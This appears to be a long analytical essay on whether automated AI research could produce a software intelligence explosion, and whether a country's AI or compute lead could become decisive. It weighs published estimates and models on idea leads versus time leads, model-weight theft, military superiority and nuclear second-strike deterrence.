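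Both halves of the fraction are uncertain. Estimates of how fast AI methods improve differ by a factor of about ten, partly because they measure different things. One estimate, which Tadepalli uses, is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Another, based on the prices of open-weight models, is that the cost of running a model at a given level on a science test fell by a factor of about three each year, after allowing for better chips. The second is more relevant to the feedback loop, because automated researchers are models being run, but it is based on a few models over a short period.

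Tadepalli measures research input by the number of staff at the leading companies. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, that number grew about 2.4-fold per year, but the companies' stock of chips was growing too. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than these estimates imply.

### Do experiments need more chips?

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes chips. A new training method may look good in theory but fail when a company tries it on a large model. A million automated researchers would therefore spend much of their time waiting to use the same chips.

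How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. The usual formula is:

R = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or automated), and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and a company multiplies its research labour by 100 without adding compute for experiments. Its research input rises 30-fold if σ is 2, and tenfold if σ is 1, where the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). If σ is 0.5, its research input doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour could make it double.

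Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when compute and labour have equal weight. If σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can raise research input only up to a ceiling. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

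Even the middle case requires a high r. Ben Cottier and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the rest is compute, and the weights on researchers and compute match their shares of spending, r has to exceed 3. Only the upper ends of the published ranges for r are that high.

To measure σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If one can easily replace the other, companies should have bought much more compute per researcher. Compute per employee did rise steeply, and the first estimate of σ is 2.58, high enough for an explosion to be possible.

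The second version instead uses as an input the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This accounts for the growth of frontier models, which makes an experiment near the frontier need more compute every year. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions, so more researchers without more experiments add nothing.

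Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the second version, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version is sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

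Those who argue that a software explosion is possible can reply that good researchers need fewer experiments. They choose better ones, design them more carefully, and test ideas on small models first. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carry over, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But human researchers already use these methods, so the methods alone don't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Nobody has shown that they will, though it seems like a skill that better researchers would have.

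Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could settle the question by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No company has published an answer.

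AI research could also run short of compute because some improvements only help large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli calculates that only a factor of about 2.6 of that gain was independent of model size. If that pattern holds, automated researchers could discover excellent methods that do little until someone builds more data centres.

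Cunningham and colleagues raise another possible explanation, that developers looked for methods that suited large models because they expected to have more compute each year. With a fixed number of chips, they might have found other improvements. We can't rule this out from the historical record, because the number of chips kept growing.

A shortage of chips is a handicap whether or not research labour can replace experiments. If it can, a developer with fewer chips could make up some of the difference with better software. If it can't, the number of chips continues to limit the pace of research, and explosive progress from software alone is unlikely.

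### How much AI research does AI do?

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build the models:

| What was measured | Result | Whose figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | about 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
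| Productivity gain from AI, as Anthropic's staff estimate it | about 4 times | Anthropic |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running coding models internally | up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain from AI, as technical workers estimate it | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems |

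All six point the same way, but none measures how much faster AI research is going. More lines of code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. OpenAI's figure shows how much the company is willing to spend on automated coding, which suggests it finds the work useful but doesn't show how useful.

Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads is the most systematic of these measures. The company divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Tadepalli points out that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks remain. If other work can't proceed until those remaining tasks are done, research could be mostly automated but only slightly faster.

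People's own estimates of their productivity are also weak evidence. A 2025 METR study found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers down, even though the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. The models have improved a lot since then, but METR's later, more positive figure comes from a survey, not an experiment.

In the laboratories' own tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on narrow optimisation problems. The laboratories also report that models have low success rates on complex debugging. So models may already be better than people at making a well-defined program run faster, but much worse at finding out why a large training run has gone wrong.

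### Has the loop become strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how useful a better model would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. They measure ability with Epoch's index. In the loop, better software raises a model's score, a higher score makes research more productive, and more research improves the software. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in software leads to a further improvement of more than 1%.

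For the first part, they estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, so a one-point rise takes about 15% more efficiency. For the last part, they assume that each 1% of extra research effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency (an r of 1). For AI research to feed on itself, a one-point rise must therefore increase research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

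The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they estimate, productivity has risen about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it were right, it would overstate the effect on research, because research needs more than labour. With METR's survey figures, the same calculation gives only 2% to 4% per point.

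So the loop probably wasn't sustaining itself over that period. But the calculation averages over 16 points of progress, and each point probably has a larger effect than the one before. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would have been 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year. They also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that it improves tenfold a year when all parts of development are included. With Ho's estimate and the growth in research input that they assume, r would be about 2, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and Anthropic's disputed 9% would exceed it. But research input may be growing faster than they assume, because companies now spend much more on automated coding, and that would raise the threshold again. The evidence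 best supports "not yet", though this conclusion is uncertain.

A loop that passes the threshold could also stop later. Cunningham and colleagues describe a growth spurt, in which AI improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% of the original compute. Even if that step needed no compute at all, training would still need half. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, using the chip better can at most double the program's speed.

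AI might also get much better at research where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, without getting better at choosing what to study. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate in such narrow abilities before it accelerates broadly. This matters to a government counting on its lead, because a system that excels at improving its own training code may still do little for that government's economy or armed forces.

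On 27 October 2026, Tadepalli published a model that allows for tasks AI can't yet do. He thinks the standard approach is wrong to add up researchers as if they were interchangeable. Taken literally, that approach implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. AI must then improve quickly in both capability, which he defines as the share of tasks it can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Improving only efficiency leaves the human tasks as a bottleneck, while improving only capability spreads the same number of automated researchers over more tasks. He calculates a return like r for each, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion.

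Tadepalli puts the return on efficiency at 1.07, which is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in staff. To measure capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. From 2023, the time horizon doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before, and he attributes slightly less than half of the growth in time horizons to better software. These estimates give a return of 3.45, well above what an explosion needs.

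Both numbers have wide margins of error. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the draws. The speed of efficiency progress was also by far the largest source of uncertainty. No explosion happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

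Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it doesn't address the objection that chips for testing ideas will run short. If that objection is right, 49% is too high. But the figure could also be too low, because the model never reaches full automation and leaves out AI researchers with much better judgement than any human about what to try.

Forecasters disagree about how soon this might happen. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is compatible with those in the METR study because his is about automation and theirs are about speed. If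 r is below 1, or experiments delay the work, a system could build its successor without help and still not cause runaway progress.

Besides the software loop, Heim described one in which revenue from AI pays for more chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this loop could help sustain an acceleration even where better software alone would not, though it would be slower because it requires building chips, data centres and power plants. The world's stock of AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. During an explosion lasting several years, the supply of chips would therefore multiply many times over, and the ability to buy them would affect the explosion's speed throughout.

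## Does a lead widen or shrink when progress speeds up?

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, with many projects contributing. He guessed that during the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have taken over the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length today. An AI developer that had such a lead when takeoff began and kept it for a few years could become as dominant as a country with a 30-year lead would have been. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would reach this position.

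Kokotajlo expected the lead to last, based on a simple model in which each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. Each project can use every public idea plus its own hoard, so the one with the largest hoard has the most to work with and pulls further ahead of its nearest competitor, even if the rest of the world together discovers far more. He imagined the leading AI companies keeping their methods secret while still reading everyone else's. One of them starts a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales cut this to six months by the middle of takeoff. He thought those six months would equal 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress, although a speedup of 10 to 100 times makes them equal to only 5 to 50 years.

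### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo found a mistake in this argument a few months later. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo (2021) explains that he had confused an idea lead with a clock-time lead. Suppose the leader is three years ahead and needs a 30-year lead for a decisive advantage. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-year lead is enough. The leader no longer has one, because the follower is also moving ten times as fast and needs only about four months to discover everything the leader has hoarded. The leader therefore still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

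If every project shares nothing, the leader's lead in ideas can grow while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose each project's stock of ideas doubles every year, and the leader has 200 ideas to the follower's 100. The leader is 100 ideas and one year ahead. Three years later, the leader has 1,600 ideas and the follower has 800. The gap has grown to 800 ideas, but the follower still needs one year to reach the leader's current total. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If one enters the ramp three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind at the top.

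In practice, a project gets many of its ideas from outside. Kokotajlo considers a leader that discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public sources, which the follower can use too. He compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both the leader's car and the follower's. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

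Suppose the leader has kept 100 ideas secret and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is one year. Research then speeds up until the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public. Even if the follower discovers nothing itself, it now gains 900 ideas a year, so those 100 secret ideas give the leader a lead of only about six weeks. The leader adds another 100 secret ideas every year, but at that rate it needs eight years to get its one-year lead back. If it kept 30% of its new ideas secret, it would need only two years.

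Kokotajlo's revised view depends heavily on this share. He thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still gain a decisive advantage. That becomes less likely as the research is spread more widely. He also reported that Christiano agreed with him that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and would need less time to do so as progress accelerated.

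A reader asked whether a decisive advantage would depend on the idea lead rather than the clock-time lead, and Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". I think both matter, for different purposes.

The outcome of a battle depends on how much better one side's weapons are that day, which depends on the ideas behind them. The leader needs time if it still has to build those weapons, test its systems or negotiate.

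A head start doesn't grow in months just because everyone is accelerating, and the follower eventually passes every point that the leader passed. Advocates of a lead often expect more than acceleration alone can deliver. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that once AI can automate AI research, any actor with even a small lead could make it insurmountable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that the first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely. To make the lead permanent, the leader must use it against the follower in time, or have something, most obviously more compute, that makes it progress faster than the follower does at the same stage of development.

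The ramp analogy also assumes that both rivals are following the same line of research. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that each new line of research starts with a burst of easy discoveries. If so, rivals who pursue different lines could each be ahead in their own.

### Two countries, one with ten times the compute

In a hypothetical example, two countries enter takeoff with fixed stocks of chips, and nothing leaks between them. If they have equal compute and one starts three months before the other, it also finishes three months earlier.

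Now suppose they start at the same time with the same software, but the leader has ten times the compute. In the growth equation, research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, ten times the compute makes research √10, or about 3.16, times as fast at any given level of software. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also assumes this exponent in its model of two rival AI powers.

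If the follower needs 24 months to get through takeoff, the leader needs 7.6. If takeoff is four times as fast, the follower needs 6 months and the leader needs 1.9. The lead is about 16 months in the slower takeoff and 4 months in the faster one. Twenty-four months is short for a slow takeoff, but the proportions hold at any length, so if the follower needs ten years, the leader needs a little over three.

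The capability gap when the leader completes takeoff is the same whether takeoff lasts 24 months or 6, because the follower has had 32% of the time it needs either way. Suppose takeoff means a thousandfold gain in software efficiency at a steady exponential rate (r = 1). When the leader finishes, the follower's software has improved about ninefold, so the leader's is 112 times as efficient. The leader also has ten times as many chips to run its software on.

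A head start gives a different result:

| | Slower takeoff (follower needs 24 months) | Faster takeoff (follower needs 6 months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal compute, leader starts three months early: lead in time | 3 months | 3 months |
| Equal compute, leader starts three months early: software advantage on arrival | 2.4 times | 32 times |
| Ten times the compute, same start: lead in time | 16.4 months | 4.1 months |
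| Ten times the compute, same start: software advantage on arrival | 112 times | 112 times |

Someone who expects a fast takeoff should care much more about being a few months ahead in models than someone who expects a slow one. Takeoff speed affects how long the gap produced by a compute lead lasts, but it gives them no reason to disagree about how large that gap will be.

The size of the gap depends on whether research accelerates. If r is 0.8, the leader's software is 56 times as efficient as the follower's on arrival, and if r is 1.25, it is 180 times as efficient. In this sense Anthropic is right that a compute advantage compounds. But at any given level of software, the leader improves only 3.16 times as fast as the follower will when it reaches that level. The exponent λ matters even more. If it is 0.3, the leader is only twice as fast, and its software advantage on arrival falls from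 112 times to 32.

Both countries would probably add chips during takeoff, which would shorten the lead in time because the follower goes through each stage later, when it has more chips. If both stocks grow 3.3-fold a year, the recent global rate, the 16-month lead falls to about nine months and the 4-month lead to about three and a half. The leader still has ten times the compute throughout, so the gap on arrival doesn't change.

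A shortage of compute for experiments would slow both countries down. But the leader can run ten times as many experiments and ten times as many automated researchers. If research has constant returns to scale, meaning that ten times every input gives ten times the research, the leader does ten times as much research at any given level of software, no matter how poorly researchers substitute for experiments. Suppose the shortage makes every step take three times as long. The follower's 24 months become 72, the leader's 7.6 become 23, and the lead grows from 16 months to about four years. The ratio of their times is still 3.16, and the gap on arrival is the same. A bottleneck in experiments is therefore a reason to expect both a slower takeoff and a longer-lasting compute lead.

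Constant returns might not hold. Human researchers are an input too, and the leader doesn't have ten times as many of them. If they still had a one-third weight in the formula where σ is 1, the leader would be only about 2.2 times as fast. But some methods may show a benefit only in experiments too large for the follower to run, which would increase the leader's advantage.

### Learning from the leader

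Gan's model drops the assumption that nothing leaks. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and has to rely more on its own research.

Gan fits the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments that the follower is about six months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. To match both, diffusion must close about 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same date and level of capability. These figures follow from the two judgments, and nobody has measured them. In a simpler version of the model, diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress would be 94% if the follower were four months behind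 and 58% if it were eight.

Followers that are "six months behind" can therefore take very different amounts of time to catch a leader that stops. One that mostly copies needs 12 months, because it runs out of things to copy. One that copies nothing but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, because it has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress. Estimates that China is about seven months behind mean that American models were at the level of today's Chinese models about seven months ago. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, they would need more than seven months to catch up during an American pause.

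In Gan's model, when both sides race at full speed through an 18-month takeoff, the catch-up time falls from 12.0 months to a low of 9.9. The lead measured in time shrinks, as Kokotajlo's correction would suggest, but by less than a fifth.

The leader can lengthen its lead by slowing the follower's own research or by giving it less to copy. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. If research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.5, slowing it by a quarter requires cutting research compute by about 44%. Small cuts of equal proportion have about the same effect. In the simpler version of the model, a 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research speed adds about 0.6 months. Secrecy and chip controls both lengthen the lead in this model, but Gan doesn't estimate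 what either would cost.

A company that kept its best models to itself would prevent competitors from distilling them, but it would also give up the revenue from selling them. Kokotajlo answered in 2019 that AI companies can go years without making a profit, and gave the example of DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year. This argument is weaker if AI makes the economy grow very fast, because a company living on old investments would soon be poor compared with companies that sell their technology. A government would have less of a problem, because it could tax the growing economy to fund a secret project.

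### Stealing the model

Theft can close the gap much more abruptly than diffusion, because anyone with a trained model's weights and enough chips can run the model. *Situational Awareness* warns that China could steal an automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and, if it were less cautious, reach superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI companies can't currently prevent a state from stealing their models. They put the companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. They think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes would get the companies to level four or five.

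In the two-country example, suppose the follower steals the leader's software when the leader is halfway through the faster takeoff. The software gap drops to zero, but the leader still has ten times the compute and starts to pull away again. It arrives about two months ahead instead of four, with software 11 times as efficient as the follower's instead of 112 times. If the two had equal compute, the theft would have ended the lead for good. A compute lead therefore partly protects against bad security, because a spy can copy weights but not a data centre, and it also makes Aschenbrenner's scenario harder to bring about. With a tenth of the compute, a reckless follower could overtake after the theft only if the leader slowed to less than a third of its full speed.

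How likely theft is during takeoff depends on whether spying speeds up along with research. Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that it mostly wouldn't, because the people and institutions involved would still be human, though he wasn't confident. Suppose spies succeed at random, on average once every two years. The chance of at least one theft before the leader finishes is then about 27% in the slower takeoff, where the leader takes 7.6 months, and 8% in the faster one, where it takes 1.9 months. If spying were also four times as fast in the faster takeoff, the chance would be 27% in both.

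This calculation probably understates the risk of spying in a fast takeoff. An intruder who is already inside the leader's network when takeoff begins doesn't need to break in again, so security on the first day may matter more than the speed of spying afterwards. Kokotajlo's example was the Soviet Union, which had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to make its first bomb. But the Soviet Union had to build an industry to use what it learned, while a country that steals a model can run it on chips it already has.

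Kokotajlo's other example is England, which tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad. He thought an AI project could keep secrets more easily than an entire economy, and would need to do so for only a few years. In the discussion of his review, he still expected spying to speed up less than AI research, but he was no longer sure this would be enough to offset the fact that leads automatically shrink in clock time when progress speeds up.

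AI could also change how well spying works. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, we don't yet know whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. They add that a thief must be skilled enough to use and improve a stolen model, but AI systems might supply some of that expertise. The leader would have stronger AI to defend its networks, and in a fast takeoff that advantage could grow within weeks. Stronger AI would be less useful against an employee with legitimate access to the weights.

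## How large an AI lead would be decisive?

Even if a country's lead survives copying and theft, having the best models falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. The leader could try to gain that advantage by inventing better weapons, by taking away its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, or by growing its economy until other economies hardly matter.

### Decades of military progress in a few years

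Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. In Situational Awareness he writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and that the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also dug in, and attackers normally need three to five times as many soldiers to dislodge an entrenched army. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks, though estimates of the Iraqi dead vary widely. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, mainly in guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights.

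Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's 20- to 30-year lead in the Gulf War. At ten times the old pace, a lead that size would take two to three years to build up. For a one-year lead to be enough, progress would have to be 20 to 30 times as fast. America's present lead of about seven months would equal only about six years of progress at the old pace if progress were ten times as fast. For it to match the coalition's lead, progress would have to be 34 to 51 times as fast, and the lead would have to stay at seven months while everyone accelerated.

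Kokotajlo had also assumed that a country needed a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution, and that the lead needed shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. To support the 30-year figure, he used chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He thought Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a modern fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition.

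One problem with Kokotajlo's thought experiment is that a country moved back in time would leave its suppliers behind. Germany in 1939 imported much of its oil, iron ore and rubber. In 1910 it would have found a world that produced far less oil and had no factories able to make parts for its aircraft. It would probably have won its first battles, but it is much less clear that it could have kept fighting long enough to conquer everyone. A country that leads in AI would not automatically lose its suppliers, but many of them are abroad, including Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch company that supplies their most advanced machines. If those suppliers stopped cooperating, the leader would have some of the same problems.

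The required lead also shrinks in proportion to the AI speedup only if every part of military progress speeds up equally. Suppose research and design take half the time, and building, testing and training take the other half. If AI makes research and design 100 times as fast and changes nothing else, military progress becomes only about twice as fast, and the lead a country needs falls from 30 years to about 15.

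Slow production doesn't necessarily remove the leader's advantage, but it gives the rival warning. In the earlier example of a faster takeoff, the leader finishes in about two months and the follower in six. If each then needs two years to build its new weapons and train people to use them, the leader's forces are ready in month 26 and the follower's in month 30. For four months, only the leader has the new weapons. That is longer than the Gulf War took, including the five weeks of bombing. But the leader would have to defeat a great power in those four months, after giving it two years to prepare.

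Aschenbrenner has two answers to this. First, he thinks robots would automate the factories too and that growth of tens of per cent a year is plausible, which would let the leader produce billions of drones. Second, to argue that a lead of only months could be decisive, he relies on weapons that need little manufacturing, such as hacking that could shut down an older military or small drone swarms that threaten an opponent's leaders. Hacking fits this argument best because the leader could turn its compute into attacks without building much else. But the defender's networks have to be vulnerable, and a military can keep some of its equipment offline.

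Other countries could also combine against the leader. Kokotajlo replied that sharing AI research is harder than sharing trade, because it depends on a small number of talented people talking to one another, and that a successful coalition would in effect be just another project. A large compute lead strengthens his reply. If the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI compute, as RAND's chart suggested in 2025, all other countries together have about a third as much as it does.

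The Gulf War also had a limited aim. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite an enormous technological advantage. So Aschenbrenner's comparison gives good reason to think a lead of a few years would win battles, though not necessarily wars, if AI speeds up production as well as design. Compute supplies the designs, the simulations and the software that controls autonomous weapons, but the leader still needs factories, materials, test ranges and officers who know how to use what the AI has invented.

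### Can a lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but China and Russia have a secure second strike, meaning they could absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even this deterrent. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

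Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that a country could rely on any of this. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, they described what an attacker would have to defeat.

Submarines are probably the hardest targets. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and distorts sound. They are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of the wakes that submarines leave. But the defender can jam the sensors, use decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or keep its submarines in protected waters near home. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses a single submarine may have gained nothing. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass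 through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, so the US Navy was at times good at tracking them between the 1960s and the 1980s, but it was never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which keep moving and hide in tunnels and under bridges. AI seems better suited to finding these, because the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. If AI narrows down where a truck might be, the attacker needs fewer warheads to destroy it. The defender can respond by hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks and driving faster. None of this requires good AI, so a country far behind in AI can still protect its launchers. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, expects AI to help with deception as well as detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence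 for Deterrence* reports his view that AI may be a "fog of war machine" that leaves deterrence intact.

Missile defence has to work in less than 30 minutes, against missiles that travel at 20 times the speed of sound among cheap decoys. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that America would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy one North Korean missile, because they have to cover the whole planet. Even a perfect shield would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a city.

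The leader could also attack the networks that carry orders to launch. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and the hardest to assess. A successful attack might blind a country's early-warning systems or delay its orders. But nuclear states have backups, including bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain orders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack would therefore mostly give the attacker time to find the remaining weapons.

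A disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of the defender's hidden submarines and launchers at once. Suppose there are 100 of them, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying them all is only 37%. To raise that to 95%, it needs a 99.95% chance against each target. This calculation treats the targets as independent, but a single type of decoy that the attacker hasn't noticed could make it miss many of them. The attacker can't check for this by rehearsing, because a test against the real targets would look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers said that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and acting on it would put the country at risk if it was wrong.

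According to the interview summary posted by Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, even a first strike that was 95% effective would not change the stakes. China has about 600 warheads, according to the forum essay. If all were ready for use, a strike that destroyed 95% would leave 30, and a missile defence that stopped 90% of those would let three through.

Strategists disagree about how much nuclear retaliation an AI lead would have to prevent to be decisive. Most academics who study deterrence think the prospect of any devastating retaliation makes a first strike pointless. The US government has long favoured damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, a lead could be valuable well before it could rule out retaliation, because a president who expected to lose less might take more risks in a crisis, and the other side would know it.

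### Cheaper weapons and longer leads

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a better case for the attacker than Aschenbrenner does. He argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the side building missiles wins any spending contest. He thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leader by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also use smaller warheads, which he estimates would reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. This might weaken the taboo against such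 a strike.

To support the tenfold figure, Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, 21% to 22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31% to 51% on making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach tenfold, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching rockets by 68% to 80%.

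Pimpale expects some of that too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because its makers sell few and must recover the cost of design and testing. This seems plausible for specialised electronics, but less so for fuel and metal.

With only the office and research savings, the $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million. A tenfold saving would make it cost the same as the missile. Pimpale's illustration, in which the interceptor costs $100,000, requires a hundredfold saving. The leader may not need a saving that large, since it would use interceptors only against the missiles that survived its first strike. But on these figures, an AI lead doesn't clearly reverse the advantage that missiles have over defences.

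The leader also has to stay ahead while it builds a missile shield. The Trump administration estimates that its planned shield, Golden Dome, will take three years, which the forum essay calls optimistic. A lead of a few months would end long before then unless the leader could extend it. Rivals would also see the satellites going up and could build more missiles or sabotage the project.

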